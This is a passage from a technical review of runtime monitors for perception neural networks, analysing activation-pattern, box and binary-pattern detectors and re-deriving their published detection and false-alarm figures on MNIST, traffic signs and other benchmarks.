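The stored set also omits information that would help estimate the error rate. It does not record how many training images produced each pattern, and the algorithm keeps a pattern even if misclassified images also produced it. For example, if one correctly classified car and forty trucks misclassified as cars all produced 1100, that pattern would stay in the set for "car".

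Bensalem and colleagues propose a monitor in which each box stores how many samples it contains and whether the network classified them correctly. The monitor rejects inputs that fall into a box of errors. They would estimate the error rate within each box and the probability that a future input falls into any of the boxes, but they leave combining these estimates to future work. Counts would help less for individual activation patterns, because many patterns have few images. If a pattern has ten images and the network classified all of them correctly, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the pattern's error rate is below about 26%.

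Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka respond to the demand for error rates by arguing that these are hard to certify too. Real driving data will very probably differ from the test data, which undermines any probability measured beforehand. Hodge and colleagues share this concern, noting that a long tail of unseen situations makes good coverage unlikely. An error rate of 1.6% measured in summer may rise to 5% in the first snow, while the sure guarantee still holds.

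This reply is a good argument against relying on measured rates alone, but it does not show that the sure guarantee can replace them. The guarantee still holds when the data changes because it does not cover how often the network errs. The share of warnings that fall on errors can change with the weather, as can the network's error rate.

Other monitors can also give guarantees that hold with certainty. If a monitor warns whenever the top probability is below 0.9, every warning proves that the probability was below 0.9. The pattern monitor differs because its guarantee refers to the training data. An engineer can look up the nearest recorded pattern and see which bits differ. An assessor can also check that the monitor meets its specification, which makes certification easier in this limited sense, but the check doesn't establish that the monitored network is safe enough.

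The stored set also does not come from a safety requirement. In ordinary runtime verification, experts first write down a property, such as a minimum distance to the car in front, and the monitor checks it. The founding paper suggests treating the comfort zone as such a property, but the comfort zone comes from the network and its training images, without any hazard analysis. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends monitoring meaningful system states instead of "opaque neural activations", so that engineers can trace each monitor back to a requirement. That is preferable where someone can write the requirement down. This is often impossible for the internal values of perception networks, and *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) still lists writing such requirements as an open challenge.

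### Three hard cases

Suppose that in the running example the network's score for "car" exceeds its score for "truck" by

1 − 0.5n₁ + 2n₂ − n₃

where n₁ to n₃ are the outputs of the first three neurons. This fits the decisions for all five training images. The monitor uses γ = 0, and the network classifies three new images as cars:

| New image | Neuron outputs | Pattern | Correct answer? | Monitor |
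|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same signs as image A, ten times the size | 19, 6, 0, 0 | 1100 | unknown | silent |
| Delivery robot, a class absent from training | 1.7, 0.8, 0, 0 | 1100 | no | silent |
| Overturned car | 0.4, 0, 0.3, 0 | 1010 | yes | warning |

#### Familiar signs, extreme values

Multiplying all outputs by a positive number leaves every bit in the pattern unchanged, so the monitor cannot distinguish an output of 1.9 from one of 19. The softmax probability does not help detect the extreme image either. With only these two classes, the probability of "car" rises from about 78% for image A to 97% for the extreme image, because the lead of the "car" score grows from 1.25 to 3.5. In a ReLU network without added constants, multiplying every pixel by ten would multiply every neuron's output by ten and leave the patterns in all layers unchanged. Most real networks have such constants,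 so the effect is only approximate in them.

A box monitor catches this case because the first neuron's values for the recorded cars range from 0 to 2.4, and 19 is far outside that range. At γ = 0, Cheng's two-bit code can also catch it if one threshold is zero and another is the largest value seen in training.

#### A new object with familiar features

The delivery robot has wheels and a windscreen-like panel, which produce the same pattern as a car. Its values are also within the recorded ranges, so a box monitor would not give a warning either. Hodge and colleagues call this problem the feature gap, where two objects can differ greatly in meaning but share features such as shape or texture.

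A stricter monitor helps only if the monitored layer still contains the information that distinguishes the new object. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied an Audi network that computes where a car should drive next. They trained a classifier on the network's late layers to recognise whether there was traffic in the adjacent lanes, but it did little better than chance. They attribute this to the network's tendency to discard information that its own output does not need. The classifier had access to the full neuron values, so on-off bits from the same layers could hardly have done better.

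A familiar pattern may not identify the class, even among the known classes. Geng, Le and colleagues looked for inputs that match the patterns of two digits at once. They could construct such an input for any pair of digits when they used only neurons that never changed state in training. After they added neurons that were stable for at least 99% of a digit's images, they could prove that no such input exists. Adding neurons can therefore remove some ambiguity, but only between known classes.

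Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot infer anything about an input's class from its values lying inside the stored region. They suggest running another kind of novelty detector in parallel.

#### A rare view of a known object

The overturned car produces a false alarm, because the network is right about it. The sure guarantee still holds, since no recorded car has the pattern 1010. Hodge and colleagues point out that an unfamiliar input is not necessarily unsafe. The harm from a false alarm depends on how the vehicle responds. Bensalem and colleagues mention switching from the advanced controller to a basic one as a possible protective measure, but an unnecessary switch could itself be disruptive.

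Raising the tolerance is a poor remedy here. The pattern 1010 is two bits from the nearest recorded one, so accepting it requires γ = 2, at which the monitor accepts 15 of the 16 patterns. Adding images of overturned cars to the training data would add only one pattern to the set. Henzinger and colleagues draw a similar distinction for boxes. A false warning just outside the border suggests that the box is too tight, while one far outside suggests that training data are missing.

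### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

Silence can prove something about the network's output if the monitor checks an assumption of a formal proof, such as a proof that the network never produces a certain output for a given set of inputs. With camera images such proofs are difficult, because nobody can express "the road bends to the right" as a condition on pixels, and the networks are often too large to analyse. Cheng, Huang and colleagues avoid both problems by analysing only the last layers:

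1. They run the training images through the network and record the smallest and largest value of each neuron in one late layer, for example −0.1 and 0.6.
2. They train a small extra network that reads this layer and recognises whether the road bends strongly to the right.
3. They use a solver to search for values within the recorded ranges for which the extra network answers "yes" and the remaining layers produce a forbidden output, such as steering to the far left.
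4. If there are none, they accept the proof on the condition that a runtime monitor checks the ranges.

While all the values stay within their ranges, the network cannot suggest steering to the far left when the extra network indicates a bend to the right. If a value leaves its range, the monitor warns that the proof no longer applies. The proof also does not cover images in which the extra network misses a bend, so Cheng, Huang and colleagues offer only a statistical guarantee when that network is imperfect.

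For the Audi network, they proved this property using data from one stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany. They could not prove that the network never suggests driving straight ahead in a right-hand bend, and they suspect that the network itself is the main reason. Minimum and maximum values for each neuron were often too coarse, because these limits allow combinations of values that no image produced. In some cases they also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons.

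*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) derives the assumption from the safety requirement instead. It calculates which sequences of perception outputs would keep the whole system safe, without analysing the perception network. A monitor can then check the network's outputs against this assumption. The paper demonstrates the method on an autonomous aircraft.

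#### Why on-off bits give a weaker assumption

The decision-diagram monitor often cannot be used in the same way, with the stored patterns as the assumption, because the patterns put no upper limit on an active neuron's value. Geng, Wang and colleagues define the "on" state of a ReLU neuron as the interval (0, ∞), and *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) represents an active neuron by the condition that its sum is at least zero. A proof based on bits alone therefore has to cover arbitrarily large values. This argument rests on the definitions, and no published experiment seems to have tested it.

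Take the property that "car" scores higher than "truck". For the recorded cars, the first neuron ranges from 0 to 2.4 and the second from 0.6 to 3.0, while the third is always 0. Within these ranges, the lead of "car" is smallest when the first neuron is at its maximum and the second at its minimum:

1 − 0.5 × 2.4 + 2 × 0.6 = 1

The lead is always at least 1, so the proof succeeds. If the pattern 1100 is the only assumption, the first neuron could output 10 while the second outputs 0.6. The lead is then 1 − 5 + 1.2 = −2.8, and "truck" wins. The solver would report this as a counterexample even if no image could ever produce such values.

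If the monitored layer is the last hidden layer, a proof for a single pattern fails whenever a neuron that is on favours the other class, because that neuron's output can grow without limit and outweigh everything else. The proof succeeds for 0101 because neither of the two neurons that are on favours "truck".

The bits exclude some combinations of values that the ranges allow. For example, the box for the recorded cars contains the outputs 0, 1.3, 0 and 0, but their pattern, 0100, is not in the stored set. Combining bits with upper limits therefore gives a stronger assumption than either alone, and Cheng's code with several bits per neuron can express both. If the monitor uses a tolerance, the proof must also cover every pattern that the tolerance adds. In the running example, a tolerance of γ = 1 increases the number of patterns from three to ten.

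On-off patterns can be enough for a proof if the solver analyses the whole network. For the digit 1 on MNIST, Geng, Le and colleagues used a pattern of neurons from all the hidden layers and proved that the network classifies every image matching it as a 1. The pattern matched 84% of the unseen test images of that digit. Such a proof starts from the image, whose pixels have a limited range, so the values of the later neurons are also limited. But the solver then has to handle all the layers, which Cheng, Huang and colleagues had avoided because networks for camera images are too large.

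## Detection results for the decision-diagram monitor

Most published figures on the monitor's error detection come from two experiments in the 2018 paper that introduced it. Cheng and colleagues trained one network on handwritten digits and another on German traffic signs, built monitors for both, and counted the warnings at each tolerance.

### The two networks

| | Digits (MNIST) | Traffic signs |
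|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers | two, with 40 and 20 channels | two, with 40 and 20 channels |
| Fully connected hidden layers | 320, 160, 80 and 40 neurons | 240 and 84 neurons |
| Classes | 10 | 43 |
| Neurons monitored | all 40 in the last hidden layer | 21 of the 84 in the last hidden layer |
| Training accuracy | 99.34% | 99.98% |
| Validation accuracy | 98.81% | 96.73% |

Both networks were small even for 2018. Their filters cover 5 × 5 pixels, and after each convolutional layer a pooling step keeps only the largest value in every 2 × 2 block. The traffic-sign network also uses batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to keep them in a similar range during training. The paper reports one trained network per dataset, so it doesn't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

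### Digits: 119 errors

The digit network misclassified 1.19% of the validation images. The monitor warned about 7.66% of all images at γ = 0, 2.01% at γ = 1 and 0.6% at γ = 2, with a warning precision of 10.70%, 21.89% and 31.66%, respectively. The paper does not report the catch rate, but it can be calculated from these percentages and the number of images. The dataset table of Henzinger and colleagues confirms that the standard MNIST test set has 10,000 images, and this number is consistent with every published percentage. A set of 5,000 images could not produce the 1.19% error rate, because 59 errors would be 1.18% and 60 would be 1.20%.

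With 10,000 images, the percentages correspond to these counts:

| Tolerance | Warnings | Errors caught, out of 119 | Catch rate | False alarms | Warning precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% | 684 | 10.7% |
| γ = 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% | 157 | 21.9% |
| γ = 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% | 41 | 31.7% |

Precision triples from the first row to the last, but the catch rate falls from 69% to 16%. The paper discusses only the change in precision. It correctly describes the γ = 2 monitor as giving no warning 99.4% of the time and having a considerable chance of being right when it does warn, but this monitor also misses 100 of the 119 errors.

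According to the abstract, the monitors can report "a significant portion" of misclassifications with a small false-positive rate. Whether this is true for the digits depends on what counts as significant and small. At γ = 0, the monitor catches most errors but raises a false alarm on 6.9% of the correctly classified images. At γ = 2, the false-alarm rate is only 0.4%, but the monitor catches so few errors that calling them a "significant portion" is generous. The middle setting probably supports the claim best, catching over a third of the errors with false alarms on 1.6% of the correctly classified images.

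#### Error rates by distance

Because each stored set contains the sets for all smaller tolerances, subtracting one row of counts from the next shows how many images lie at each Hamming distance from the nearest pattern recorded for the predicted class:

| Distance | Images | Misclassified | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pattern on record) | 9,234 | 37 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 565 | 38 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 141 | 25 | 17.7% |
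| 3 or more | 60 | 19 | 31.7% |

The error rate rises at every step, and an image three or more bits away is about 80 times as likely to be misclassified as one with a recorded pattern. This is the strongest evidence in the founding paper that the distance carries information about errors, despite the earlier doubts about what a single bit means. It also suggests that the monitor could output the distance itself, which would be more useful than a plain warning. A component that merges data from several sensors could then give the classification less weight as the distance grows. To get the distance, developers would only have to build the diagrams for γ = 0, 1 and 2 and look up each pattern in all three.

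In 37 of the 119 errors (31%, first row of the table), the network produced a pattern already recorded for the class it wrongly predicted. The monitor can't catch these errors at any tolerance, since raising γ only removes warnings. Catching them would take different information, such as the size of the neurons' outputs or the patterns of an earlier layer.

#### Which tolerance is best

The counts allow a better choice of γ than precision alone does, if a developer can say how many false alarms one missed error is worth. Going from γ = 1 to γ = 0 catches 38 more errors and adds 527 false alarms, about 14 for each extra error. Going from γ = 2 to γ = 1 catches 25 more errors at the price of 116 false alarms, or 4.6 each. The 19 errors caught at γ = 2 cost 41 false alarms compared with having no monitor, which is 2.2 each. Among the tested settings, the best choice is therefore:

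| A missed error is as bad as | Best setting |
|---|---|
| fewer than 2.2 false alarms | no monitor |
| 2.2 to 4.6 false alarms | γ = 2 |
| 4.6 to 14 false alarms | γ = 1 |
| more than 14 false alarms | γ = 0 |

In a car, a missed error could easily be worse than 14 false alarms if a false alarm only makes the vehicle rely briefly on another sensor. False alarms matter much more if each one triggers hard braking. The setting that the founding paper highlights, γ = 2, is best only within a fairly narrow range of how harmful a missed error is relative to a false alarm.

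The error rate among accepted images is 1.19% without a monitor. It falls to 0.40% at γ = 0, 0.77% at γ = 1, and 1.01% at γ = 2. Of the three monitors, only the strictest (γ = 0) makes a large difference for a safety case that needs a low error rate on accepted inputs.

#### How far to trust the numbers

A precision of 19 out of 60 has a 95% confidence interval from about 20% to 45%. The catch rates are somewhat more certain because they are based on 119 errors. The match with 10,000 images also suggests that, for the digits, the "test set" in Cheng and colleagues' abstract is the same as the validation set in their results. If so, the figures are slightly biased towards good results, as described earlier.

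A larger gap is that the results include no comparison with another monitor. A monitor that picked its images at random would have a precision of 1.19%, so the three settings are about 9, 18 and 27 times as precise as chance. But softmax probabilities would also beat chance, and they require no extra computation. A fair test would be to flag the 201 images with the lowest top probability and count how many of the 119 errors are among them. If the count were 44 or more, the diagram would add little at γ = 1 unless it caught different errors.

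Cheng and colleagues mention that the network may assign a high probability to an answer that their monitor flags, but they do not say how many of the flagged errors had a high probability. That number would show whether the monitor finds errors that a probability threshold misses. The closest published evidence comes from Henzinger and colleagues, who applied a probability threshold to the inputs that their box monitor had accepted and found no combination that was clearly better.

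### Traffic signs: probably 240 images

For the traffic signs, the founding paper gives four tolerances:

| Tolerance | Images with a warning | Warning precision |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| γ = 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| γ = 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| γ = 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

In the last row, the monitor gives few warnings, and more than half of them are correct. These percentages are probably based on a very small number of images, though the paper does not give the number.

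A precision of 54.54% is almost exactly 6/11, and no smaller number of warnings produces it. If 11 warnings make up 4.58% of the images, there were 240 images. The other rows then also give whole numbers, as long as a few of the published percentages were cut off after two decimals instead of rounded:

| Tolerance | Warnings, out of 240 | On misclassified images | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
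| γ = 0 | 79 | 8 | 71 |
| γ = 1 | 36 | 7 | 29 |
| γ = 2 | 17 | 7 | 10 |
| γ = 3 | 11 | 6 | 5 |

These counts are inferred, not published. A set of 480 images would also fit, but only if all eight counts of warnings and errors were even. Henzinger and colleagues list 12,630 traffic signs in the full test set, but that number does not fit. A warning rate of 4.58% would mean 578 or 579 warnings, and no whole number of errors among them gives a precision of 54.54%.

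If the inference is right, the best precision figure in the paper is based on only eleven warnings. One more or one fewer error among them would change it by nine percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 25% to 80%. The rise in precision is more convincing than its final value, because between γ = 0 and γ = 3 the false alarms fall from 71 to 5, while the errors caught fall only from 8 to 6.

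The tolerance therefore looks much more useful here than for the digits, where it removed most of the correct warnings as well. One likely reason is that there is less training data per class. The traffic-sign dataset has 39,209 training images for 43 classes, an average of about 900 per class, compared with about 6,000 per digit. With so few images, the recorded set has many gaps, and ordinary stop signs often produce patterns one or two bits away from a recorded one. This would also explain why the monitor gave warnings for about a third of the images at γ = 0, even though it read only 21 neurons. Henzinger and colleagues had a similar problem with boxes on this dataset and responded by using coarser clusters and enlarging the boxes by 10%.

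#### What counts as an error for a stop sign

The catch rate for the traffic signs is unknown because the total number of errors among the 240 images is unknown. The monitor flagged eight misclassified images at γ = 0, but it may have missed others. The network's overall error rate of 3.27% doesn't settle the total, because it presumably covers all 43 classes. It cannot come from the 240 images alone, since seven errors would be 2.92% and eight would be 3.33%.

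The paper also does not explain how the images for this experiment were selected. They may all be images that the network classified as stop signs. In that case, the errors are other signs misclassified as stop signs, and the experiment matches how the monitor works on the road. Or the images may all show real stop signs, in which case the errors are stop signs that the network classified as something else.

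The published percentages fit both readings, but the second would make the results much weaker. On the road, the monitor looks up the set for the predicted class, so it would check a stop sign misread as a speed limit against the speed-limit set, which did not exist in this experiment. Comparing such an image with the stop-sign patterns is also an easy test, because the network's answer depends directly on the monitored layer, and an image classified as a speed limit will tend to have a pattern unlike that of a stop sign. This reading would make it less surprising that six of the eight flagged errors differed from every recorded pattern by more than three bits, on only 21 neurons.

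Other researchers can rerun experiments of this kind with Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg's *nn-dependability-kit*, an open-source collection of tools for testing, verifying and monitoring neural networks. It includes worked notebooks for runtime monitoring on both datasets.

### A third application without figures

The founding paper also describes a monitor for a system that finds the front car, the vehicle directly ahead on a motorway. One component detects vehicles and another detects lanes. A neural network receives the lane information and the rectangles around the detected vehicles, and selects one rectangle as the front car or returns a special class if there is none.

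Such a network would be an interesting test because its inputs are positions and shapes instead of pixels, and choosing the wrong front car has an obvious effect on driving. But Cheng and colleagues report no warning rate, precision or accuracy for it, so the case study shows only that they applied the method to a driving system, not how well it works there.

### Novel classes: patterns, probabilities and boxes

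The experiments so far used images from classes that the network knew. Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on novel inputs as part of their evaluation of boxes. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures in the same format, the procedure was as follows:

1. Train the network on the first k of the ten classes, with k from 2 to 9.
2. Build each monitor from the same training images.
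3. Run the network and the monitors on the test images of all ten classes.
4. Count correct warnings, missed errors and false alarms as percentages of all test images.

They used the digit network from the founding paper and trained it for 10 epochs, or passes through the data, on the digits and for 30 on the clothing. Further experiments indicated that it made little difference which classes were known. They compared three kinds of monitor:

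- The decision-diagram monitor read the 40 neurons of the last hidden layer, as its inventors recommend.
- A softmax monitor warned if the top probability was below a threshold, set at 0.9 or 0.99 and adjusted for the number of classes. With two classes the top probability is never below 0.5, so a threshold of 0.9 became 0.95.
- The box monitor read 283 neurons in the last four layers for the digits, and 602 neurons in the last five layers for the clothing.

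A bar chart shows the results side by side for each number of known classes. Henzinger and colleagues do not give the percentages as numbers, and their discussion of the chart does not mention how the activation patterns performed. They do say that the softmax monitor did poorly when the network was trained on only a few classes. A separate plot illustrates why, using a network trained on three classes of clothing. For most images of an unknown fourth class, the network still gave nearly all the probability to one or two of the three known classes, just as it did for images from those three classes.

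Even exact percentages would not show whether on-off bits or ranges of values detect novel inputs better, because the box monitor read seven times as many neurons on MNIST and fifteen times as many on Fashion-MNIST. In their conference slides, Henzinger and colleagues say they used activation patterns only on the 40-neuron layer because of the computing resources required. They left the patterns out for CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, where memory ran out. The comparison also depends on the tolerance γ, which they do not state. The patterns would probably catch more novel inputs and raise more false alarms at γ = 0 than at γ = 2.

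A later experiment gives some idea of how much the extra layers help. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, in *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, repeated the design of known and unknown classes with the same network architectures. Their monitor sets a normal range for each neuron, two standard deviations either side of its average for the class, and warns if too many neurons fall outside their ranges. On MNIST it detected 73.5% of the novel images from the 40-neuron layer alone and 80.0% from all four fully connected hidden layers, but the share of false alarms among its warnings rose from 6.4% to 9.8%. If boxes behave similarly, reading several layers gave them a modest advantage. Hashemi and colleagues compared their monitor only with boxes, so this experiment has no figures for activation patterns either.

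#### Why precision looks better in novelty tests

Precision in such a test cannot be compared with precision in the founding paper, because the network makes far more errors. About 80% of the test images are novel with two known digits, and about 10% with nine. The network necessarily misclassifies every novel image, so with two known digits even a monitor that warned at random would have a precision of about 80%.

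Suppose the monitor performed as it did on the digits at γ = 0, where it caught 69% of errors and raised false alarms on 6.9% of the other images. If half of 10,000 images were novel, it would give about 3,450 correct warnings and 350 false alarms. Its precision would be 91%, compared with 10.7% in the founding paper, even though it would be no better at distinguishing errors from correct answers. Novel objects are presumably much rarer on a real road than in either test, so most warnings could be false even with a good monitor.

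### The race-track trial

Cheng (2020) reports the only published trial of this family of monitors in a physical setting, a laboratory race track. The network took camera images and computed waypoints, the points through which the vehicle should drive. Because the network is not a classifier and predicts no class, one stored set has to cover all the training data.

The trial also differed from the founding paper in what it measured. A warning counted as a false alarm if the vehicle was within its intended operating conditions and nothing unusual was happening. The monitor was supposed to detect situations that Cheng had created and left out of the training data, including darkness, a construction site and ice on the track. The trial did not measure whether the waypoints were wrong in these situations.

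The best standard monitor raised false alarms in 0.62% of cases and warned at a "substantially higher rate" in the new situations. Cheng then built robust monitors, which allow for small changes to each training image. These reduced the false alarm rate to 0.125%, with roughly the same detection rate.

#### How the robust construction works

A robust monitor does not record only the values that a training image produces. It also records what those values could become if every pixel, or every value in some chosen earlier layer, changed by up to a fixed amount Δ:

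1. For each training image, compute a lower and an upper bound for every monitored neuron.
2. If both bounds are above the neuron's threshold, record a 1.
3. If neither bound is above the threshold, record a 0.
4. If the threshold lies between them, record a free bit.

Cheng computed the bounds layer by layer with interval arithmetic. To find a neuron's smallest possible sum, the method uses the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight, and it does the reverse to find the largest. The resulting range includes every value that could occur, but it may be wider than necessary because there may be no single image that produces all these extremes at once.

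In the running example, image D had the outputs 0.2, 3.0, 0 and 0. Suppose a small change to its pixels could move the first neuron's output anywhere between 0 and 0.6, but could not switch any other neuron on or off. The monitor then records -100 instead of 1100. If no other training image produces a new free bit, the stored set grows from three patterns to four and includes 0100. A tolerance of γ = 1 would accept 0100 too, but it would also add six other patterns. The robust construction adds a pattern only when the network's calculation suggests that a slight change to a training image could produce it.

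Changes larger than Δ can still cause false alarms, for example a shadow that darkens part of the track.

#### What the trial leaves open

The method works with on-off bits, several bits per neuron, or minimum and maximum values. Cheng does not state which of the three produced the race-track figures, so the trial may not have used a decision diagram. The trial therefore supports the robust construction in general but provides little evidence about on-off patterns.

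The paper also gives neither the number of images nor the detection rates. The false-alarm rate fell from 0.62% to 0.125%, a reduction of 80%. This would fit a test with about 800 ordinary images, in which false alarms fell from five to one. Larger tests would also fit, but if the counts were this small, the size of the improvement would be quite uncertain. Detection described as "roughly the same" could also have fallen noticeably.

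At ten images per second, 0.62% means a false alarm every 16 seconds on average, and 0.125% means one every 80 seconds. The second rate is well below the 1% that Cheng considers unacceptable, but it would still annoy a driver if each alarm had a visible effect. Some of the other monitors in the trial had no false alarms, but Cheng found that they rarely warned about anything. The counts for the digits show the same trade-off.

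### Evaluations since then

No evaluation published in 2025 or 2026 appears to include the decision-diagram monitor. Research on binary patterns has continued with detectors that don't use the diagram, and Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe these detectors as state of the art. Other researchers have moved to box monitors. Dario and colleagues cite the founding paper as an example of judging a monitor by the network's errors, but they chose a box monitor for their own experiment on finding runways in landing images because it is fast and its algorithm is simple.

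Their network was a version of YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, which locate objects in an image as well as naming them. In 2018 Cheng and colleagues had listed YOLO among the next steps for their method and expected the method to apply to it directly. Nobody seems to have published detection figures for the method on YOLO.

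## Binary-pattern detectors that do without the diagram

One line of research used the binary patterns of Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka without the decision diagram. Its main detector, by Olber and colleagues, stores the training patterns as rows of an array. For each new image, it counts the bits that differ between the image's pattern and the nearest row, and warns if the count exceeds a threshold.

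### The same decisions from a plain array

The program finds distances with XOR, an operation that compares two bit strings and returns a 1 wherever they differ. Counting the ones gives the Hamming distance. For the recorded cars in the running example and two new patterns, the results are:

| Recorded pattern | XOR with 0100 | Distance | XOR with 0010 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1000 | 1 | 1110 | 3 |
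| 1101 | 1001 | 2 | 1111 | 4 |
| 0101 | 0001 | 1 | 0111 | 3 |

The smallest distance is 1 for 0100 and 3 for 0010. With R for the set of recorded patterns and τ for the threshold, the detector warns about a pattern p if

min { H(p, q) : q in R } > τ

The smallest distance is at most τ exactly when some recorded pattern lies within τ bits of p, which is also the condition for p to be in the decision diagram's stored set at tolerance γ = τ. With the same layer, the same recorded patterns and a fixed threshold, the two monitors therefore accept the same images. An array with τ = 1 would have caught the same 44 digit errors as the diagram with γ = 1, with the same 157 false alarms. The soundness argument also applies to the array.

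The array also provides the distance itself, which can serve as a graded score. A single diagram covers only one tolerance, so trying another requires enlarging the set again, whereas with an array the developer only changes one number.

The two methods may differ in which patterns they record. Cheng and colleagues keep a separate set for each class and leave out misclassified images. Olber and colleagues' formula takes the minimum over all training patterns, but the later paper *Detecting Out-of-distribution Objects Using Neuron Activation Patterns* (Olber, Radlak and colleagues, 2023) describes the same detector as searching only the patterns of the predicted class. If the array covers all classes, it includes image E's pattern 0011, so 0010 is one bit from the nearest row instead of three.

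Searching the array takes longer as the training set grows. Olber and colleagues run the comparisons in parallel on a graphics processor, though a narrow layer hardly needs one. A 40-bit pattern fits into a 64-bit machine word, so an ordinary processor should be able to compare it with the patterns of 6,000 recorded digits in microseconds. For very large training sets, they also suggest search trees or approximate nearest-neighbour search. An approximate search can miss the nearest row and report too large a distance, so a warning could occur even when a similar pattern is on record.

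### Patterns from convolutional layers

A convolutional layer with 512 channels of 28 × 28 neurons, as in VGG-16, would need 401,408 bits at one bit per neuron. Olber and colleagues reduce each channel to one number, by default its largest value, which leaves 512 numbers. The maximum does not depend on where in the channel it occurs, so moving the object by a few pixels should change the pattern much less than it would with one bit per neuron.

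Zero would be a poor threshold for these maxima, because a channel's maximum is zero only if all 784 of its neurons are off. Olber and colleagues therefore choose a percentile p and set the lowest p percent of the maxima to 0 and the rest to 1. One of their definitions suggests a separate percentile for each channel, computed over a dataset, but their explanation and the later paper both describe a percentile computed within each image.

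Under that reading, p = 90 gives a 1 to about 51 of the 512 channels, whatever the image shows. The bits record which channels respond most strongly, so an active channel can still get a 0. Apart from ties, every pattern has the same number of ones, so any two patterns differ in an even number of bits, and thresholds of 2 and 3 give the same detector.

Olber and colleagues found no layer that worked best everywhere, so they combine an odd number of layers in one of two ways:

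- Each layer compares its own distance with its own threshold, and the majority decides.
- The program subtracts each layer's threshold from its distance, after scaling both, and adds up the differences.

Decision diagrams, one per layer, could reproduce the majority vote if the layers were narrow enough, but not the sum, because each diagram gives only a single yes-or-no answer. Voting with nine layers instead of three raised the average accuracy on VGG-16 from 79.6% to 83.3%. On ResNet-50, a deeper network with shortcut connections between layers, it made almost no difference (77.8% and 77.5%).

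### The argument from inactive neurons

A binary-pattern detector discards the size of each neuron's output, which needs some justification. Olber, Radlak and colleagues prove in *Supplementary material for Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns* that a neuron that is off for a training image receives no weight update from that image. In the main paper, they infer that binary patterns may be sufficient and that "we do not need to operate on network activation values".

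The proof applies the chain rule to one weight. Let a neuron have the weighted sum z and the output a = ReLU(z), and let w be its weight for an incoming value o. If E is the network's error on the image, then

∂E/∂w = ∂E/∂a · ReLU′(z) · o

The slope ReLU′(z) is 0 if the neuron is off and 1 if it is on. The gradient for an inactive neuron's weights is therefore zero, so the image does not change them.

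For an active neuron, the gradient is ∂E/∂a · o, so it is proportional to the incoming value o. If the first neuron in the running example output 19 instead of 1.9 and the error signal ∂E/∂a stayed the same, the weight from this neuron to an active neuron in the next layer would change ten times as much. The bits determine which weights an image can change, but the amount of change also depends on magnitudes.

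The theorem is also about training, while a monitor works with fixed weights. It does not show whether novel images differ from ordinary ones in their bits or in the size of their outputs. For the percentile patterns, it does not match the bits, because a channel whose bit is 0 may have hundreds of active neurons and receive updates through all of them.

Experiments provide better evidence that the bits carry most of the information about the class. In *The Sign Code*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded only whether each output in the last hidden layer was positive. They classified each test image by a majority vote among the training images with the nearest patterns. This was about as accurate as the full network in wide, deep networks, but clearly worse in narrow or shallow ones.

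They also replaced the magnitude of every hidden output in a ResNet-18 with a random number but kept its sign. The network still classified 93–95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, whereas flipping 20% of the signs reduced its accuracy to chance. In a fully connected ReLU network, randomising the magnitudes lowered accuracy by about 36 percentage points.

These experiments tested classification, and novelty detection may need different information. If the signs largely determine the class, a novel image that the network classifies as a car will tend to have the signs of a car, and may differ from real cars mainly in the magnitudes. *Sparsity as a Key* (2026) reports that novel images activated the core features of their assigned class, but more weakly than real members of that class did. *DAVIS* (2026) builds on the observation that ordinary images produce larger feature values than novel ones.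 A bit registers weaker activation only if the value falls below the threshold. If the threshold is a percentile of each image's own values, it falls with them, so a uniform weakening changes no bits.

Yahiaoui and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison. They fitted boxes to one summary value per channel. This was either the share of neurons that were on, which depends only on bits, or the smallest or largest value before the ReLU. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random novel image scores higher than a random ordinary one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

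The share of active neurons did best for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on very different novel images, with 0.958 against 0.943 for the smallest value and 0.933 for the largest. It did worst for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, when the novel images were similar to the training data, with 0.721 against 0.779 and 0.758. In the other two combinations of training set and novel images, the three summaries were within about 0.01 of each other. On-off information can therefore be enough to detect obvious outliers, but ignoring magnitudes worsens detection when the novel images resemble the familiar ones.

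### Results on 308 dataset combinations

Olber and colleagues evaluated their detector with three datasets at a time. The network learned its classes from the first, the detector used the second as examples of novel images for tuning, and the third supplied the novel images for the test. This is harder than testing on the kind of outlier used for tuning, and closer to real use, where nobody knows what the novel inputs will be. They ran 308 such triplets and averaged the results. Their 2023 figures include these:

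| Detector | AUROC, VGG-16 | AUROC, ResNet-50 | Time per image, VGG-16 | Time per image, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary patterns | 0.914 | 0.857 | 8 ms | 15 ms |
| Mahalanobis | 0.884 | 0.846 | 217 ms | 86 ms |
| ODIN | 0.865 | 0.856 | 10 ms | 28 ms |
| Top probability | 0.762 | 0.762 | 2 ms | 7 ms |

The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the neurons' values lie from a class average, accounting for how the neurons vary together. ODIN smooths the softmax probabilities and slightly alters the image to separate familiar from novel inputs. The comparison does not include the decision-diagram monitor.

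The patterns have a large lead on VGG-16 but beat ODIN by only 0.0006 on ResNet-50. Results also varied with the training data. On VGG-16 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, the patterns scored 0.929 and Mahalanobis 0.843. On CIFAR-10 the patterns scored only 0.836, behind eight other detectors, the best of which was ODIN at 0.915.

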